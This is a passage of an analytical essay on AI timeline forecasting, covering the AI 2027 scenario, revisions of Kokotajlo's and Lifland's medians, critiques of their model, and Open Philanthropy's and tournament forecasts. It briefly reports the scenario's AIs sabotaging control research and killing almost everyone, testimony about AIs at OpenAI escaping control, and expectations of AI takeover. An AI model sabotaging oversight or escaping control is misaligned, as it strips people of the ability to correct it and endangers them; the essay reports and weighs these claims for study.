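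Kokotajlo's record is good but hard to score, because he attached no probabilities to his 2021 story. Many writers described the future of AI that year, and readers remember the one whose story came true. Kokotajlo said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. Luck is a poorer explanation for the order of events, because he worked that out by asking what the obvious next step would be once each technology existed.

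Kokotajlo then joined OpenAI, where part of his job was forecasting AI. He resigned in 2024, partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

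### The story and the year

The story follows a company called OpenBrain. By early 2027 its AIs have almost fully automated coding, and China steals the best of them. AIs then take over the research, each generation building a better one, and reach superintelligence by December. Staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging work on how to control them, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, and the AIs spend 2028 and 2029 building a robot economy that can run without people, then kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps control.

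A story this detailed is unlikely to come true in full. If it made ten independent claims, each 80% likely, all ten would be right only about 11% of the time. Lifland discussed this problem with Filan on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP. The authors had to choose some goal for their AIs, for example, and he recalled giving the one they chose a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Choosing the likeliest event at every step makes a scenario too dull. Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month of something extremely strange. Over the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027, that would give a 63% chance of at least one such event, but a writer who always picks the likelier outcome would never include one. The authors therefore tried to get the main points right and make the details plausible.

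AI 2027 treated the date as one of its main points, but Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027, when writing began in 2024, to 2028 by publication. By then 2027 was only his mode, the single most likely year. Alexander said the team kept 2027 because it was still the mode and "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland also told Filan that moving the story back a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Other members of the team had later medians than Kokotajlo's, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

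His post carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But *AI 2027* kept its title, and people who never saw the blog post had little reason to think of the scenario as the fast end of a range. When Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025, Kokotajlo interrupted to say that he now guessed 2028. The *Times* still headed the interview "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The authors added a note about the mode and the median to the top of the scenario's web page on 22 November, more than seven months after publication.

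By Lifland's account, Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave about a 20% chance in early 2026 that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027. Suppose it doesn't. If an uninformed speaker has a 10% chance of being right, as in the aquifer example, a listener who knew of the 20% forecast should lower their trust from 50% to 47%. A listener who took the title as a 95% forecast should lower it to 5%.

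Lifland said that he and his co-authors wrote two endings for AI 2027 partly to avoid seeming more certain than they were. This made the outcome look uncertain, but both endings branch off late in 2027, so a reader could doubt that everyone would die and still take the year as settled.

### Eight years of medians

In their January 2026 correction, Lifland and colleagues published a history of Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AGI, with links to most of the statements it draws on.

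| When | Median | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Lifland's guess, from Kokotajlo's 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| Late 2020 | 2030 | Kokotajlo gave even odds of a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| Late 2022 | 2027 | His view after joining OpenAI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | His view when *AI 2027* came out |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | His own words, with "lots of uncertainty though" |

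The first two rows are not quite forecasts of AGI. Kokotajlo gave no median in 2018, and a point of no return could come before or after AGI. His forecast did move much earlier, from 2070 to 2030, but the 40-year difference is approximate.

The later rows look more like the pattern Bostrom complained about. If 2027 means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median in December 2022 was four and a half years away. In January 2026 it was December 2030, almost five years away, so his date had moved later by slightly more than a year per year. He did give reasons. When he moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he cited an argument by Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, and a slowdown in the returns from the basic stage of training.

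Lifland's median moved much further. It was 2060 in 2021, when he assumed that people who worry about AI were biased towards early dates. It fell to 2050 in 2022, after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on two tests of maths and general knowledge, and to 2031 by April 2025. By November 2025 it had risen to 2035. The two men's medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and five years apart in late 2025.

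### What the title bought

The group counted almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks, and a YouTube video about the scenario later drew millions of views. Lifland told Filan that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, recommended the scenario but added that "nobody has a crystal ball."

The most powerful known reader of AI 2027 is JD Vance, the US vice president, who told Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". That is an unusual success for a small non-profit organisation, but it isn't clear what Vance took from the scenario. *se gyges response to ai 2027* argues that people mostly read it as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI. If so, it could make a government less willing to slow down. A reader replied that American officials had seen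 every new technology as a race with China for over a decade, and that it was remarkable for a vice president to discuss a pause at all. Both could be right, since a vice president can worry about losing control of AI and still refuse to let China get ahead.

Lifland was fairly happy with the name. He told Filan it was one reason so many people, more than the authors had expected, focused on when AGI would arrive. He thought this was good overall, because many people came to believe that AGI could arrive quickly. But some fixated on exactly 2027, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median estimate.

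Lifland was more disappointed by what followed. The group had offered prizes for rival scenarios, hoping that a concrete story would give critics something to argue with. People did send some in, but he found them less exciting than he had hoped, and he wished more people had built on the work. In July 2026 the group published another scenario with a year in its title, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group calls it "The least bad plan we currently know of", and it mainly recommends what governments should do.

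### Checking the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the forecast in detail. The physicist had intended to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but examined it because it kept spreading.

AI 2027 drew on a published model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming much faster and more cheaply than its staff. The model relied on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times how long people take to do tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI can complete with a given success rate, such as 80%. That length, called the time horizon, had been doubling every few months.

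AI 2027 gave about 40% probability to a curve on which the length of task AI can do keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. From a starting length of 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The doublings never total more than 45 months (4.5/0.1), however many there are, so on this curve AI can do tasks of unlimited length within four years, whatever length it starts from. When one Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for superhuman coders was still the middle of 2026.

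The critic titotal accepted that a formula that eventually breaks down can be a fair approximation for a few years, but found little evidence for this one. The forecast also treated the 10% as certain, although it strongly affected the result. When titotal drew six curves that each arguably fitted the data, their predictions for the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

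Lifland told Filan that titotal had made some good points, and he changed the model. The group also promised a $500 reward. But Lifland thought the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting, and he disagreed with some of its technical objections. In July 2025 he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

Because AI 2027 gave the reasoning behind its date, a critic could find errors two years before that date. This isn't possible when a speaker says only that superintelligence is coming. But the model had less to do with the story than many readers probably assumed. The team worked on it late in the project, and Lifland said that it mainly explained their reasoning and barely changed the story. The choice of 2027 rested mostly on Kokotajlo's judgement, which the critique didn't test.

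### Declared wrong before the date

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 to some disappointment, David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, in Axios, reports his argument that five American companies were competing closely, that nobody had a monopoly, and that people still had to set goals for the models, prompt them and check their work. He was attacking the idea of a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI pulls away from all the others, and he didn't mention a date.

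This criticism applies to something *AI 2027* did predict, that OpenBrain's competitors would be three to nine months behind it. The authors later judged that the real gap between the leading American companies was zero to two months. But in the story the take-off doesn't begin until 2027, so a close race in 2025 couldn't refute it.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, attacked the timing. He called the notion of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete. Kokotajlo's median that August was the end of 2029. The year in his title, 2027, was more than a year away and, as of early December 2026, still hasn't begun. Krishnan had declared the forecast wrong before its date had passed, on the evidence of one disappointing product. Kokotajlo called the two men's posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

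Other people who warn about AI answered that their case had never depended on an early date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Obsolete that it "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that if AGI were possible within even the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it. AI 2027 is harder to defend this way because it has an early year in its title.

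The group drew more criticism when it changed its numbers. At the end of December 2025 it published a new model, and in January *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Inc* magazine's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", which misstates the *AI 2027* story, where people die in 2030 and only in one of the two endings.

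The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a version of the *Guardian* story, is more careful than its headline. It says that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess and quotes Kokotajlo as saying that his group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published AI 2027. It also says that the new forecast gives no date for the destruction of humanity, so the headline is wrong to describe one as delayed.

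The article gives the early 2030s as the new date for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Those appear to be Lifland's figures. The group's website used his settings by default and said so beside the graph, but Lifland and colleagues complained that *The Guardian* and other papers had presented the results as Kokotajlo's. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and his mode from 2027 to 2028.

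The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus had already called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction". In early 2026 he made a broader complaint, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, about people who say AGI is near. He argues that their predictions gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He partly blames this for the Defense Department's pressure on Anthropic to let it use AI for surveillance and autonomous drones. He adds that there may be "a boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI arrives. He doesn't single out *AI 2027*, and his main example is a tweet by the physicist Max Tegmark.

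Marcus mostly describes the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. The officials in his account believed the warnings too readily and drew the wrong conclusion, much as se gyges thinks readers of *AI 2027* did. Marcus fears that trust will be lost later, but he offers no evidence that this has started.

Marcus also made a forecast that can be checked. In a draft from the summer of 2025, he listed weaknesses of language models, including counting letters, following the rules of chess and judging how likely their own beliefs are to be true. He wrote that expecting developers to solve all of them within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That period ends in the summer of 2028, so his deadline, like Kokotajlo's, has not yet passed. Marcus agrees that society should work much harder on AI safety, and writes that even 10 to 20 years would not be a lot of time.

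### The authors grade 2025

The story begins in mid-2025, so its earliest predictions could be checked by early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the story predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Subject | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
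| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the group estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Its averages by subject ranged from 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. The group chose the lower figure because it thought the higher ones gave too much weight to that one subject.

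AI 2027's grading of its own predictions compares well with Kurzweil's. The group behind it published a spreadsheet of its scores and preferred the less flattering average. It also admitted that some successes had been easy, because several of its predictions about how companies train AI were already true when AI 2027 came out. But the group was still grading itself. It judged most of the story's descriptive passages to be on pace, and no outsider seems to have scored them as Armstrong's volunteers scored Kurzweil's predictions. One reader asked how the group could grade the leading company's advantage without saying which company was ahead, and complained that "frequently" had no clear meaning in a passage about how often companies update their models.

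The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up research on AI software. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because the authors had since decided that they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. At the end of that year, the speedup had only about reached the level they had assumed for the start of the story.

The 80% time horizon for coding had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the graph originally published, which contained an error. The forecast would therefore look like a success to anyone who had run the code but a failure to anyone who had relied on the graph. The model also had serious flaws, as titotal had objected, so it is odd that it did well on its main measure in its first year.

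If events continued at 65% of the story's pace, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With an allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range became mid-2028 to mid-2030. The group guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a take-off would begin in 2027.

### Back to 2027

The next three revisions all made the dates earlier. They concern different milestones, which are easy to confuse.

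| Milestone | Meaning | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo's median in January 2026: late 2029 | April 2026: mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | Kokotajlo's median in August 2026: end of 2028 | November 2026: likely during 2027 |
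| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Kokotajlo's median in January 2026: end of 2030 | November 2026: 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Replacing researchers is harder than replacing programmers, so the shift from a date of mid-2028 for programmers to a date of 2027 for researchers is larger than it looks.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizon, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shorter horizon removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate, and the faster rate shortens each remaining doubling by a month and a half. Lifland's median moved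 from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The April post was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", a response to the suspicion that forecasters like these only move their dates later.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August. Their dates had moved only slightly earlier, but they had found better ways to estimate them and felt "somewhat more confident". They relied less on the time horizon, partly because nobody knew what length of task would correspond to an automated coder. Instead they extended the trend in how much AI was speeding up programmers at AI companies.

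On 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. His opening statement, which he published as Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, didn't mention *AI 2027*. He said AI companies could succeed in automating their whole research process "any year now", and guessed there was about a 50% chance of this by the end of 2028. He asked the senators to make AI companies more transparent and to move computing power away from the race to automate research. *AI 2027* had probably helped him get the invitation, though he was also well known for the way he had left OpenAI.

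Six weeks later his number was out of date. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026.

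Lifland and colleagues had good reason to doubt their model. One outcome with a 4% chance doesn't prove a model wrong, but it would favor, by a factor of ten, a rival model that gave the same outcome a 40% chance. They looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion. Instead, they relied mainly on several simple methods, most of which extended recent trends, and got dates for a superhuman AI researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also reran the old model and kept only the runs that matched the new speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a slower speed-up in May 2026, the date came out later.

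The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use information about a single company, Anthropic. METR was also unsure of its estimate and would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure were 1.3, AI's share would be smaller still, and the evidence would have been much less surprising under the old model. The authors wrote that they had hurried because the matter was urgent and that their work might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

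Other people were also changing their dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, thought AIs might take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also gives a section to the many sceptics. Press coverage changed direction too. Ten months after reporting that an expert had pushed back the expected date of superintelligence, the press was reporting that experts thought it could arrive "as soon as next year" (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

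The senators who heard Kokotajlo in September might reasonably have planned around the end of 2028. Frequent updates are honest, but they make each one hard for officials to use, and there is no sign that the newer figure reached everyone who heard the old one. Planning for the earlier part of his range would have protected them. He had told them it could happen in any year, and a 50% chance by the end of 2028 implied a substantial chance before then.

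### When 2027 ends

In June 2025 *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggested using the scenario as a test of the whole movement. If the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, the post argues, people who worry about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. It compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level, which investors set in advance because they may not think clearly later. The post also warns that, if nothing happens, believers could offer the excuse that the scenario itself changed events by going viral.

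A reader objected that 2028 was the wrong test. Most people who predicted fairly early dates thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and about 80% of registered predictions were later than the one in *AI 2027*. Judging everyone by the boldest group would be like judging the AI researchers of 1972 by Simon and Minsky.

That was a good reply in 2025, but the AI Futures Project itself can no longer rely on it. In early 2026 its lead author could have pointed to his 20% estimate. Now the whole group says that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, so being wrong should damage its credibility more. The forecast's only condition is that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and outsiders should be able to check that.

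It will be harder to tell whether the milestone itself has arrived. The definition depends on which of two staffs a company would rather have, and no company is likely to test that by firing all its researchers. Unlike Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, this forecast has no judges or procedure for settling it. Outsiders will depend on what companies choose to show them. Kokotajlo complained in his testimony that when AIs at OpenAI escaped control in several incidents, METR was allowed to investigate only one, with six days on the premises.

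## Forecasts that were too late

If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, many careful people will have set their dates twenty years or more too late. Some of them took the risks of AI seriously and controlled much of the money for reducing those risks. A date set too far off can do great harm, because people who trust it prepare too late. It is less clear whether it damages the forecaster's credibility as much as a date set too near.

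### Open Philanthropy's dates

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, made the risks of AI a major priority in 2016. Its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, gave part of the reasoning in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). He saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2036, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support the 10% figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He wouldn't have ranked the cause so highly without this view.

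Karnofsky's forecast of "at least 10%" is hard to refute because it is consistent with transformative AI arriving in 2027 and with 2036 passing without it. But it was enough to decide where money should go.

The dates people remember come from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a median date of 2052. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called her method the best available for a "best guess estimate". Cotra's own median was about 2050. In her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she moved it to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that she now thought AI that could automate most AI research would be enough to count, because it would soon produce AI that could do the rest.

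Astral Codex Ten attributes most of Cotra's error to her forecast of the effective computing power behind AI (the amount of computing, multiplied by how efficiently developers use it). She expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year, and it grew about 10.7 times. Starting from 2020, a trillionfold increase would take until 2042 at the first rate and until 2032 at the second. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she assumed that better methods would add about 30% a year, and they added about 200%. She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on the 30% estimate, which she took mainly from one paper on image recognition.

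Strictly, nobody can score her median yet, because her report defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, and the economy is nowhere near that. People who call the forecast too late are relying on another forecast, that transformative AI is now close.

### Did the late dates steer the money?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a critique from late 2025, Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had expected AGI in thirty years or more and put the chance of ruin below 10%, and that these beliefs "were in control of funding" (Yudkowsky, 2025). Open Philanthropy's forecasts mattered because, as Astral Codex Ten noted, it probably held most of the field's money.

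He didn't accept the 10% chance by 2036 as a defence. He asked readers to imagine a passenger on a sinking steamship shouting at the others to get to the lifeboats. As a few start to listen, somebody in a much more expensive suit stands up and announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within the next week. Everybody sits down again, though the number may be defensible.

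Yudkowsky asked people who knew better to contradict him, and several tried. The organiser of a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said that eight staff members had drawn their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The claim about Oxford was therefore wrong, at least for those eight.

The claim about Open Philanthropy is harder to settle. In the LessWrong discussion of the same post, one participant defending the funder's staff said that many of them had expected AI in less than thirty years. The participant also said that they had aimed most of their AI safety grants at early arrival, because they thought they could make more difference if AI came soon. Yudkowsky had asked for evidence that people with earlier dates controlled large sums, but he got mostly recollections. Somebody could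 test this account by sorting the old grants by how soon each was supposed to produce results.

In another recollection, a participant described a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took early dates seriously but demanded secrecy. They feared that speaking openly would persuade others that AI was important to build but not that it was dangerous. If the account is accurate, some insiders expected earlier dates than the public was told, which helps the funder's reputation for judgement but hurts its reputation for candour.

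Other participants thought Cotra deserved credit as well as blame. Anthropic had said that it expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" by early 2027, and *AI 2027* had named the same year in its title. One participant argued that if those dates prove much too early, Cotra was right to push against them. The same participant also considered Yudkowsky, who had tweeted in December 2022 that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Read as a median forecast for AI able to destroy humanity, the tweet implies about 2028. If such AI arrives after about 2037, the participant thought, Yudkowsky's hints will have been less accurate than Cotra's explicit numbers.

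Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things, and that he had told Cotra only which way she was wrong. So far he looks right about the direction. He also criticized early dates, saying that when he looked at the title *AI 2027* he saw its authors "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet".

Cotra's report also helped Kokotajlo reach an earlier date. He recalled going through her spreadsheet when it came out, changing the numbers he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030. A forecast of "decades away" would have given him no numbers to change. Yudkowsky objected that a method that can give either 2030 or 2050 is uninformative, and that Kokotajlo's intuition must have come before the calculation. Kokotajlo accepted that intuition played a central part, but said that working through the model had changed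 his intuition.

### When the questions expired

Tournaments give better evidence than arguments because the organisers fix the questions beforehand. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, gathered 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) to forecast threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to expire. Four of the 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests.

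| Test | Chance experts gave to what happened | Chance superforecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems for school students | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the group with the better general forecasting record was further off. Yudkowsky suspected that forecasters had sensed what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. A participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that the superforecasters' timelines were much later than Open Philanthropy's. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and that of 2050 to cost $300 million. Cotra's public forecast was much higher,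 at $1 billion for 2025.

The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen in 2024 to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy had no clear connection with how likely people thought a catastrophe was. The results support people who said AI would move fast, but they don't show that those who fear it are right.

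Forecasts were still too late after 2022. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a listener who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. When Todd wrote in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, many readers accused him of believing hype. Later that year he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% in September 2026.

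The largest miss Todd found was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd himself had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But most of the forecasts he scored were about test results and company revenue, and he and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

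Forecasters have corrected these errors at very different speeds. Todd's early forecasts often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. According to Croxton, the forecasting group Sentinel did not move its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 until November 2026. Mowshowitz thought many of that month's revisions were people "fixing their failure to update previously", since AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

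### "Effectively proven wrong"

Late forecasts don't always name a year. Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks were also making a forecast when they dismissed the warnings after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Krishnan denied that AGI was "imminent", a word as vague as "could". If he meant within a year, he was right by most definitions of AGI, but if he meant before 2029, it is too early to judge, and the evidence has moved against him.

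Many people who worried about AI were also moving their dates later that summer. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a safety researcher extended the current trend and found that AI would need another four years to do month-long software tasks reliably. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains part of the shift. Much of the recent improvement had come from giving models more time to think, and developers couldn't repeat that without far more chips. The officials were right about the direction of opinion, but they were wrong to treat a slower year as proof.

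Within months, AI progress was outpacing forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes successive new models exceeding its writer's expectations. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who had moved to METR, forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. In February a model reached roughly 12 hours. By March she had raised her guess to over 100 hours, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

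### Who gets blamed

The trust calculation used for the aquifer applies the same rule to forecasts that were too late as to those that were too early, because it depends on how much probability each forecast gave to what happened. Suppose a listener gives even odds to Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a rival's forecast of 50%. If transformative AI arrives by then, the listener's trust in Cotra's forecast should fall from 50% to 17%. If it doesn't, trust in the rival's should fall only to 36%.

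In the volcano experiments, participants did mark down an expert who had called an outcome unlikely when it then happened. But they learned the outcome moments after reading the forecast. Outside the laboratory, a forecast that is too early is proved wrong on a date known in advance, while one that is too late is proved wrong only when the event happens. By then people have other things to think about or, if the event is human extinction, nobody is left to judge the forecast.

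Two public lists of AI forecasts mostly record predictions that were too early. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts and marked four as missed, all of them too early, including Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one hit was AI's gold medal in mathematics, but the scorecard leaves out the forecasters who had given it a 2% chance. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) starts with Simon and Newell and covers decades of predictions that were too early, including the "three to eight years" that Minsky said he never gave. Both sites are small and unsigned, and they are better evidence of which errors people enjoy collecting than of what those errors cost.

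Forecasters whose predictions came too late have faced criticism but few visible consequences. Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's median, while Astral Codex Ten published a respectful post-mortem of her report, calling it "incredibly prescient" in many ways. She now works for the organisation whose measurements many forecasters rely on. The Forecasting Research Institute published its superforecasters' poor results on AI and continued to ask superforecasters about AI. When the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon solve major open problems in mathematics, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", and Todd brought up Marcus's comment a year later. Krishnan and Sacks don't seem to have suffered either, beyond Kokotajlo's insult and similar complaints.

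These are anecdotes, and the comparison is weaker than it looks, because people whose forecasts were too early have often kept their standing too. Simon still won prizes, and Kurzweil still earned speaking fees. The main difference is that early forecasters are ridiculed more. Nobody seems to have measured an audience's trust in forecasters before and after a technology came sooner than they said. Late forecasters are also less exposed as individuals. Someone who said 2050 in 2020 was wrong alongside most of the profession, whereas Kokotajlo's forecast was published under his name.

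Cautious people may therefore favor later dates without noticing. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that Cotra's estimate had followed social fashion but couldn't demonstrate it, and another participant said they believed it less after looking into it. In 2016 Karnofsky worried about the opposite bias, that researchers who answer surveys about AI might be enthusiasts who expect it too soon.

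How much a wrong date harms everyone else depends on how they use it. If a city expects its aquifer to last until 2050 and it fails in 2034, people go without water while engineers build a pipeline. If the city expects it to fail in 2034 and it lasts until 2050, the city has paid for a pipeline sixteen years early. An early date for AI can also do harm, by drawing in investors or encouraging a race with China, so a late forecast isn't always so much worse than an early one.

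In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. The outcome will soon test some of the late forecasters.
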